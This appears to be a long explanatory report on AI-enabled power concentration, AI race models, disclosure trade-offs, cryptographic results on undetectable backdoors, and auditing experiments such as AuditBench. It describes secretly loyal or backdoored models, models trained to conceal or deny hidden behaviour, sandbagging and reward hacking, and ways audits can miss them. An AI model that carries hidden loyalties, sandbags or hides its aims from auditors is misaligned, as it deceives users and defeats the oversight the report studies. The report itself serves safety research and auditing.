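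Forethought's main security concern is insiders, especially senior executives who might demand a model without safeguards. It suggests requiring several people to approve such access and having separate teams handle different stages of development. Ordinary corporate secrecy keeps outsiders away but doesn't restrict executives. A company that announces tighter security could mean either kind of measure, so outsiders need to ask whom the new measures restrict.

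How widely to share a model depends on what it can do. Forethought would make strategic advice and general office skills widely available, because they mostly benefit people and would be dangerous if only one actor had them. It would give hacking tools first to those who secure critical systems. It would give the ability to conduct AI research to employees and auditors, so that nobody could plant loyalties that others couldn't detect. It would not share military research widely, but would have several government bodies oversee it. Above all, it wants to avoid a single actor having a dangerous capability. Even withholding the capability from everyone carries this risk, because anyone who gets around the restriction will be the only one to have it.

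None of this requires open weights, since auditors and legislators could use a model on the company's servers. That would protect the weights from copying, but the company could cut off access. Two users of the same model would still have unequal power if one had a thousand times as many chips. A secretly loyal model could also work at full strength for its principal while deliberately doing worse for everyone else. If such a model were shared, access would seem equal when it wasn't, unless someone had inspected the model closely enough to find the loyalty.

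80,000 Hours points out that more government supervision of AI companies would make a coup by an executive harder but could make one by officials easier. A determined leader might also remove safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't change its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Safeguards that a determined plotter could defeat might still stop most of these people.

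### Why people might not notice

Almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, would lose if a handful of people came to control all the important decisions. Hadshar nevertheless argues in 80,000 Hours that people might not resist because they might not realise what was happening. Those who seek power have reasons to hide what they are doing, and even honest companies may struggle to describe their models without leaking sensitive information. Events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers might be biased towards the companies that built them, by design or through carelessness. Powerful actors could also tailor persuasion campaigns to individual legislators.

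Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for a US government council on AI. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with another company, Paradox AI, because the combined firm would control 60% of the computing power used for US AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause a collapse and let China overtake the United States. When citizens ask their personal AI assistants, most of which run on Apex or Paradox models, the assistants argue that the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The council's systems have been subtly favouring Apex, but less advanced models can't detect the traces of this bias.

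Publishing the council's documents would not help much in this story, because most people would ask the same assistants to explain them. They would need advice from models whose developers had nothing to gain from the merger.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, was sceptical because people have always worried about misinformation, and a study from a few years ago found that most still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than one might expect. Qureshi added that users know better than to treat ChatGPT as an impartial source on OpenAI. Hadshar agreed that AI might improve people's understanding. But she expects that people will eventually need AI to keep up with events, and thinks that how journalists and judges get their information may matter more than what the general public believes. Users might abandon an extremely biased assistant,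 but they could easily overlook a bias like the care-home assistant's 56 recommendations in 100.

### Losing influence without a plot

Power could also concentrate without anyone trying to seize it. According to the argument known as *gradual disempowerment*, economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As machines become more competitive, companies and governments will face pressure to replace people, and those that resist will lose out to those that don't. These pressures reinforce one another. For example, a government that wanted to protect workers might depend on taxes from the companies replacing them.

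In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", under which governments that get most of their revenue from oil or diamonds often neglect or exploit their people. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a healthy democracy. It may have avoided the curse because it had strong institutions before it had oil, which would be encouraging for today's democracies, or because it depends less on oil, which would be worrying if AI came to supply nearly all government revenue. There are too few examples to show which explanation is right.

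Hadshar expects elections to continue in countries like the United States, but a small group would decide foreign policy and investment. Parties would use biased AI systems to help choose candidates, and unemployed people would vote for whoever offered the best state payments. Qureshi objects that retired and unemployed people keep their votes even though they produce little. Hadshar accepts that democratic values matter, but she doesn't want to rely on them alone, partly because most of the world's people don't live in democracies.

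Disclosure is less useful here because nobody is hiding a plot. Regular figures on a government's revenue from AI companies, or on how many official decisions it has automated, could alert people to the trend. But even if its citizens understood the problem well, a country that slowed down alone might still fall behind its rivals. Hadshar sees one possible opportunity in manual labour, which may become more valuable for a time because it will be harder to automate. People could use that extra bargaining power to strengthen institutions.

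### Openness and the pace of competition

Most of these scenarios treat exclusive access as dangerous, which seems to favour sharing as much as possible. In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sharing code and methods does make one group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, but also keeps rivals closer to the leader. The leader then has more to lose by pausing to work on safety.

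Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead of its rivals and needs six months to make its next system safe. It can do that work and still be first. If openness has cut its lead to one month, it must accept second place, persuade its rivals to wait, or release the system before it is safe. Mathematical models of such races show that the result depends on exactly what the competitors learn about one another.

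Bostrom thought partial openness might avoid much of the problem. A project could let outsiders contribute to its safety work and examine its goals without sharing the methods that would help competitors catch up. This matches the distinction between informing people about a system and giving them its capabilities. However, safety research can also make a product more useful and so speed up the race.

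Forethought accepts that a single national project could reduce racing and protect model weights better, but counts the risk of a coup as a reason against it. 80,000 Hours adds that even if a sole developer would face less pressure to cut corners, the competition to become that developer could make everyone more reckless beforehand.

### Amodei's order of dangers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" appears in about 2027, with 50 million members who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. One of his questions is who might use such a country to seize power. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies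 and then AI companies.

Amodei admits that naming AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for someone who runs one. In a passage that Axios quotes, he writes that these companies control large data centres, have the greatest expertise in using their models and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. He adds that they could use their products to "brainwash" those users and that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. In an interview the following month, reported by Fortune (2026), he said power had concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident".

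Amodei says that nothing in the essay implies "certainty or even likelihood", so the order is not a set of forecasts. He also has a stake in it, because putting China first supports the export controls he favours, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His warning about AI companies is more persuasive because it goes against his commercial interests, although it does them little harm unless binding rules follow. Mowshowitz finds the companies' fourth place "curious", and argues that AI will favour whoever has the most capital and the most capable systems that will cooperate with them. By that reasoning, the leading companies could rank higher.

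Amodei recommends starting with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that make AI developers monitor their models and publish the problems they find. He would add stricter rules if clearer evidence of danger emerges. He also opposes selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to China. Mowshowitz supports both policies but regards transparency as only a beginning, and asks what Anthropic would support next.

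### Force, theft and the number of attempts

Some critics doubt that AI could make a coup so easy, because seizing a country takes physical force and most of the public has to go along with it. Qureshi told 80,000 Hours that armies are slow to adopt new technology and that their existing suppliers resist replacement. Hadshar finds this slowness worrying, because an army with little experience of vetting AI might suddenly have to deploy it in a crisis. But the Manhattan Project, her best example of speed, still took four or five years, and a similar timeline would give legislators and journalists some time to object.

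A coup may not need much force. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that some succeeded with only a few battalions because other units didn't intervene. Plotters often succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won. In one scenario, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support. Independent sources of information would defend directly against this, because other officers could find out that most of their colleagues hadn't joined. These past coups are weaker evidence about mature democracies, where coups have almost never happened.

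Forethought also describes a company that bypasses the army by having its robots secretly build a drone force. This requires advanced robotics, a huge industrial base and years' worth of invention in a few months, so it needs much more to go right than a coup that uses weapons the army already owns.

A would-be dictator may also hesitate to rely on AI that might not obey. 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason power might stay distributed. This protection would weaken as developers learned to make models more obedient, unless they also trained the models to refuse illegal orders.

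A model kept secret may still be stolen. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights could use them secretly, and the public in the developer's country could not hold it to account. Publishing the weights would deny the thief a monopoly, but it would also give them to everyone who had been unable to steal them. When a capability is dangerous, the threat of theft is therefore a better argument for stronger security than for release. Intruders might instead alter the model, and Forethought warns that they could make it loyal to a foreign power.

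Spreading capable models more widely could also mean that more people try to seize power. Suppose three actors have a powerful model, each has a 2% chance of attempting a coup in a given year, and half of all attempts succeed. The expected number of successful coups is 0.03 a year. It is also 0.03 if 3,000 actors have the model, each has a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year, and 1% of attempts succeed because so many others can resist. But the second case has about three attempts a year, compared with one every 17 years or so in the first, and even a failed coup can kill many people.

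## Mathematical results: when information raises risk, and what inspection cannot find

Bostrom worried that openness keeps rivals close to the leader, who then has more to lose by pausing for safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier paper he co-wrote (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models part of this worry mathematically. It shows how the risk of disaster in a race to build the first powerful AI changes as the competitors learn more about one another.

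### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e, which the paper calls enmity, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when µ is small.

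Armstrong and colleagues find a Nash equilibrium for each of three conditions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its level by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

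A team that knows only its own capability, x, takes more care when x is higher, because it is then more likely to win without taking risks.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. When the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can draw level by choosing s − Δ. Its payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to draw level.

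| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

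In an example with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, two teams turn out to have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 0.6 and wins, with a risk of 40%. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses only 0.3 because the gap is narrow, and the risk is 70%.

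Now suppose the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.2. The risk is still 25% if the teams know neither capability, and 30% if each knows only its own. But it falls to zero when both teams know both capabilities, because the weaker team cannot catch up and the leader can take every precaution.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these risks:

| Setting | Nobody's known | Own known | Both known |
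|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information raises the danger. In their model, complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. But when teams already know their own strength, also learning their rivals' strength can raise or lower the danger, and the third row shows a case where it lowers it.

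Complete ignorance was a more realistic condition in 2013. According to the paper, research groups at the time knew their resources but had little idea how hard advanced AI would be to build. Today's leading companies know far more about their own models and can test one another's products.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 70%, 75% and 75%. On those figures, publishing weights or methods that bring new teams into the race would raise the risk more than letting existing teams watch one another. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill.

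### When knowing more makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, any lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the state with the lower score may still win by luck. If one state leads by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, that chance is about 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

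When luck matters, a state that cuts corners gains little. Two states therefore have less reason to abandon safety if they learn that they are equally capable, and they still compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. It remains at least as safe for states to know no one's capability as for each to know only its own.

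The researchers illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, hoping to convince the United States that competing was pointless. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Public knowledge of this large gap might have calmed the race. The launch of Sputnik intensified the race because it showed the Americans that they were slightly behind and could still win. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

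It is hard to say how decisive a lead is in AI. A company that falls a few months behind can still sell its products, which suggests that m is low. If AI speeds up AI research, as many scenarios about seizing power assume, a small lead could become permanent and m would be high. Information about the technology itself matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing between a pause and a race with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. It suggests that a frontrunner may be more willing to race if it knows exactly how much capability it needs to win.

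People may also act less safely when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of human players competed for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Unsafe moves paid more and brought the finish closer, but made the winner more likely to suffer a setback. Falling behind led players to act unsafely. The race models predict this for a team that is slightly behind, but not for one with no hope of winning.

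### Watching a rival over time

Teams in these models choose their safety level once, but real companies can change course. After Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow down together, the economists Fudenberg and Koh examined in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) whether such restraint could last without government help. In their model, two firms can adjust their speed between 0 and 1 at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

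The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to match safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), joint pacing cannot last, because each firm would do better by racing. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last even when firms hide their progress.

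Between those two values, secrecy can determine whether pacing lasts. If a new model stays hidden inside the company for a period L before release, a firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. For example, if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed (g = 1/2) and models stay hidden for six months, the racing firm gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed. Provided the hazard never reaches the upper value, pacing can last only if L is below a certain limit.

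Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. For example, a firm could let in an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced models. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay in revealing progress, so transparency makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

The result differs from the 2013 one mainly because the competitors can do more with the information. In the 2013 model, each team makes a single choice, so it can use news of a close rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that keep watching each other can also punish cheating, and the prospect of punishment discourages it.

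### Capability is not the same as internals

All these race models concern what competitors know about one another's capability. A company can reveal its capability, for example by publishing a test score, without revealing anything about its system's internals. The care-home firm could publish such a score without revealing its assistant's loyalty. It could also show an auditor the training examples that taught this loyalty without telling competitors how advanced its next AI system was. The race models therefore provide no reason to hide a system prompt or a behaviour specification.

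Releasing weights is different, because a weaker competitor that downloads them may move closer to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker one leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. Helping it catch up could therefore remove that restraint. But a leader can also share some discoveries in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* finds that such pacts can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

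The models also measure the risk of an accident, not the concentration of power. In the 2013 model, a team that builds a perfectly safe AI and uses it to rule everyone else counts as a success. Someone who fears that outcome more than an accident could accept a somewhat higher risk of an accident in exchange for more information about the teams.

### Attackers, defenders and the speed of repair

Disclosure can inform people who might misuse the information, as well as competitors. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when publishing a finding helps people misuse it more than it helps others protect themselves. They identify several factors, which often lead to opposite answers for software and biology.

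| Factor | A flaw in widely used software | A method for making a virus spread more easily |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have learned it anyway? | Often, because many people search the same code | Less often, because few people have the skills and equipment |
| Can each side understand and use it? | Both can, sometimes within days | A few attackers might; most defenders cannot act on it directly |
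| Will more people work on a defence? | Yes, starting with the software's maker | Yes, but only specialised laboratories can help |
| Does a good defence exist? | Usually, because a patch can close the flaw | Perhaps, but a vaccine may fail |
| How quickly can the defence reach everyone? | Automatic updates can take days or weeks | Trials, manufacture and delivery can take months or years |

A rough calculation shows why the last factor matters. Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, there is a 30% chance that attackers already know about it, and it will stay open for a year if the finder keeps quiet. The expected exposure from keeping quiet is 3.6 million computer-months. If the finder publishes the flaw with a patch that takes an average of one month to reach each computer, exposure is one million computer-months. If the patch takes six months, exposure is six million, and more attackers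 will be trying to exploit the flaw. In this example, publication reduces expected exposure only if the patch reaches computers in less than 3.6 months on average.

Software researchers often improve these odds by telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing once a patch is ready. That would do little for a dangerous pathogen, since nobody can quickly update the human immune system. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers shouldn't simply adopt the habits of computer security. Some uses of AI exploit human weaknesses that are hard to fix, such as a readiness to trust a convincing fake message.

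By the same reasoning, some disclosures about AI systems are riskier than others. If a researcher publishes a way around a chatbot's safety filter, the company can repair the filter for every user at once. If the model's weights are already public, nobody can repair every copy, so publishing the weakness helps attackers for longer. A report that an assistant favours its owner's care homes barely helps attackers and lets families protect themselves immediately. How much released weights help attackers in practice has to be measured by experiment.

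### A warning that competitors also hear

Publication can help defenders and still speed up a race between AI developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders repair the flaws. Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that competitors also learned from the announcement how far Anthropic had got. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work, though Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

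In Ding's model, a laboratory has proof of a danger and can publish it or keep quiet. If it publishes, defenders take precautions, but a rival may speed up, because dangerous abilities tend to appear in advanced models. The most advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

A government might offer rewards to encourage warnings. As long as the rival responds to only some warnings, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes the rival, so the rival speeds up four times as often. An official who counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would miss this increase.

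In Ding's analysis, if a laboratory chooses to give a warning when its only gain is a lower risk of accident, the expected benefit must outweigh the danger from the rival's response. Ding therefore does not conclude that laboratories should stay silent. Rewards weaken this guarantee because a laboratory might then publish for the money. A confidential channel for some reports can also make public warnings less likely to provoke the rival. This supports giving details of a dangerous capability to those who can defend against it before publishing them.

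### What "undetectable" means

The case for showing auditors a model's internals assumes that they could find problems there. Cryptographers have tested this by asking whether a trainer could plant a backdoor that nobody could find, even with the full weights.

The definition of undetectability uses a guessing game. An inspector receives a model that is equally likely to have come from an honest trainer or from one who planted a backdoor. The inspector may study every weight and run any test, then must say which trainer made the model. The backdoor is undetectable if no inspector can do noticeably better than random guessing.

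This guarantee has two versions. A backdoor is *computationally* undetectable if no inspector could do noticeably better than guessing in a feasible amount of time. This version always rests on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, as does the encryption that protects online banking. A backdoor is *statistically* undetectable if even unlimited computing power would not help, because honest and dishonest trainers produce almost the same range of models with almost the same probabilities. If those probabilities differ by 1% on the standard measure, total variation distance, even a perfect inspector would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

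### Three results on hidden backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model passes every accuracy test. But the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so it can sell approvals.

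The paper's first theorem covers an inspector with only black-box access. It applies to any such classifier and assumes only that there are secure digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message is genuine. The trainer can then produce a backdoored version of the model, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the two versions give different outputs. Even someone who has seen many altered applications can't create a new one without the key.

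Another theorem covers an inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies only to certain simple models that learn from randomly chosen features of the data, including a network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that some problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" when customers hire others to train models.

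*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to neural networks produced by any training method, provided the trainer *obfuscates* the finished network, scrambling it so that it works as before but nobody can understand how. The theorem assumes that a very strong form of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible, and that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The paper extends the method to language models by also assuming a way to hide messages in text.

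This result covers far more models in theory than in practice, because known methods of obfuscation this strong are much too slow for large networks. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. An auditor could also reject a scrambled model, but the researchers point out that firms have legitimate reasons for scrambling, such as protecting trade secrets and personal information in the training data. A regulator who accepted those reasons could lose the ability to find a backdoor.

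The most recent result needs no scrambling. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a trainer can plant statistically undetectable backdoors in networks of many layers, if the networks meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input using random numbers that training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
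- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as in a digital image.

The trainer can take any input and produce a different one that the model treats as almost identical. For example, an image-matching system might accept a false match. Nobody else can feasibly find such a pair if the mathematical problems behind next-generation encryption are as hard as cryptographers generally assume. The proof that inspectors can't detect the tampering doesn't depend on that assumption.

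An honestly trained network of this kind also contains such pairs of inputs. A dishonest trainer differs from an honest one mainly in knowing how to find them. An inspector with unlimited time could find a pair too, but this would not show that anyone had tampered with the model.

### How much the theorems cover

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues is strongest when the first layer compresses its input heavily. If the input has r times as many numbers as the layer's output, the difference between honest and dishonest models shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r, while the trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2ʳ. At r = 10,000, ignoring smaller factors, the difference is about 1%.

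They also tried the method on a small network that compares pictures of clothing. Its first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, a ratio of only about three. For that ratio, the same rough formula gives a difference of 57%, so a perfect inspector might be right up to 79% of the time. In separate tests on single layers, none of the methods they tried came close to matching the planted backdoor. But they acknowledge that some of these tests used settings so extreme that the proof of statistical undetectability no longer applies.

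Large language models don't meet the three conditions, because their developers train the first layer along with the others. The earlier white-box result has a different weakness. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, in one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the backdoor does. An inspector still couldn't detect that backdoor, but its owner would gain no special power from it.

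More importantly for secret loyalties, these backdoors leave the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. They are therefore closer to a loyalty that appears only after a code word than to the care-home assistant's constant bias. The theorems do not show that a constant bias could be hidden from the journalist's test, and they do not cover a model that looks for its own ways to help its principal.

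The theorems prove that, for the kinds of model they cover, no method of inspecting weights will catch every backdoor, but some backdoors may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer who plants one by corrupting the training data will probably leave traces. Only experiments on trained models can establish whether auditors can find such traces.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

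A bank doesn't need to know whether its loan model has a backdoor if it can stop the backdoor from working. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such defence, adding small random changes to each input before running the model. The bank could run the model many times on each application, slightly varying the income and loan amount each time, and take the most common answer. If the secret signal that triggers the backdoor lies in the last few digits, the random changes will usually destroy it.

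Adding noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the signal is. A trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design the backdoor to survive it, and enough noise to destroy a larger signal might make the model useless. For a language model, the closest equivalent might be rewording each question before it reaches the assistant. That could remove a code word, but it would not affect a loyalty that is always active.

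The bank could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoors they build from digital signatures can survive this. They leave open whether backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can also survive it.

### What training records can add

In the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues, and in the result on deep networks, the dishonest trainer uses the same data and training method as an honest one and changes only the choice of random numbers. Inspecting those numbers afterwards doesn't reveal the tampering, because they appear random. A customer can prevent this kind of tampering by supplying the numbers before training. Several organisations could also generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one is honest.

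The trainer would then have to prove that it used those numbers and followed the agreed method. Cryptographers have methods for producing such proofs, but these take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also best suit a customer who chooses the data and method and only rents computing power. The companies that build advanced AI choose the data and method themselves, so a proof that one of them followed its own plan would not show that the plan was harmless.

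An auditor would therefore need to read the plan and the data as well as check the proof. If the care-home firm had to prove that it trained the model only on the files it disclosed, those files would have to include the examples that taught the preference.

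## Controlled experiments: can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

To measure how often auditors find a secret loyalty, researchers have to use models they have tampered with themselves, because nobody knows which commercial models, if any, carry one. In an *audit game*, a red team trains a model to pursue a hidden aim, and a blue team that doesn't know the aim investigates the model. The organisers then compare the blue team's answer with the real aim. If they give several blue teams different kinds of access, the organisers can also learn which disclosures help.

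Many later experiments build on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to conceal that it had learned *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the scores that guide training instead of doing what the developers want. Four human teams with varying access investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found its hidden aim. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questions never worked under realistic conditions, but that a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often name, could help to recover the aim. Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

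Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had only ten models and one blue team, which acted as the auditors. The blue team had to identify models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, and black-box access was not enough. Some other methods looked promising when the researchers tried them afterwards, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging, and they warn that such successes are weak evidence about a blind audit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start each game without knowing the answer.

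### What questions alone can miss

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, for reasons beyond the difficulty of guessing what to ask. A black-box test can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but can't prove that there isn't one, however many good answers the model gives. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give are often not the ones behind their answers. If a family asked the care-home assistant why it had picked the owner's home, for example, it might cite the garden and leave out the ownership.

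With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a particular failure, rather than trying inputs one by one. This works best on images, because pixels, unlike words, can change slightly. For language models, auditors can make the small changes to the activations instead.

Auditors can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to that claim. The test would be less useful for the care-home assistant. The name of each home appears in the question, so the activations would almost certainly distinguish the homes whether or not the assistant favoured one.

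Documents and data can help an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can run different ones, and details of who rated the model's answers in training may suggest whose prejudices it reflects. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

Casper and colleagues respond to developers' fear of leaks by pointing out that more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Auditors could also design their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they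 don't measure how much better auditors do with more access.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to make that kind of measurement. It consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. One of these is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

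Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing an AI system that behaved that way. The researchers then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method taught them to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. It investigated every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which made more than 11,000 investigations.

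| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers that the tool begins and the target finishes | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, but without automatic batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
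| A tool that alters activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues class these tools as black-box because they don't read or alter activations. But the tools can involve writing the start of the model's answer or having the model play the user, which an ordinary chat app doesn't allow. A company could give auditors this access, and anyone with open weights can do both without the company's permission.

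Having a model write the user's messages can reveal what it was trained on. The models that favoured Anthropic's researchers tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The agent rarely found it with chat alone, and no tool that read activations helped. A loyalty that depends on a code word might be exposed in the same way, if the model included the code word in an invented user's message.

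Tools that read or altered the target's internals helped on only some models:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success from adding such a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 percentage points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Up 0.9 points, from 33.5% to 34.4% |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

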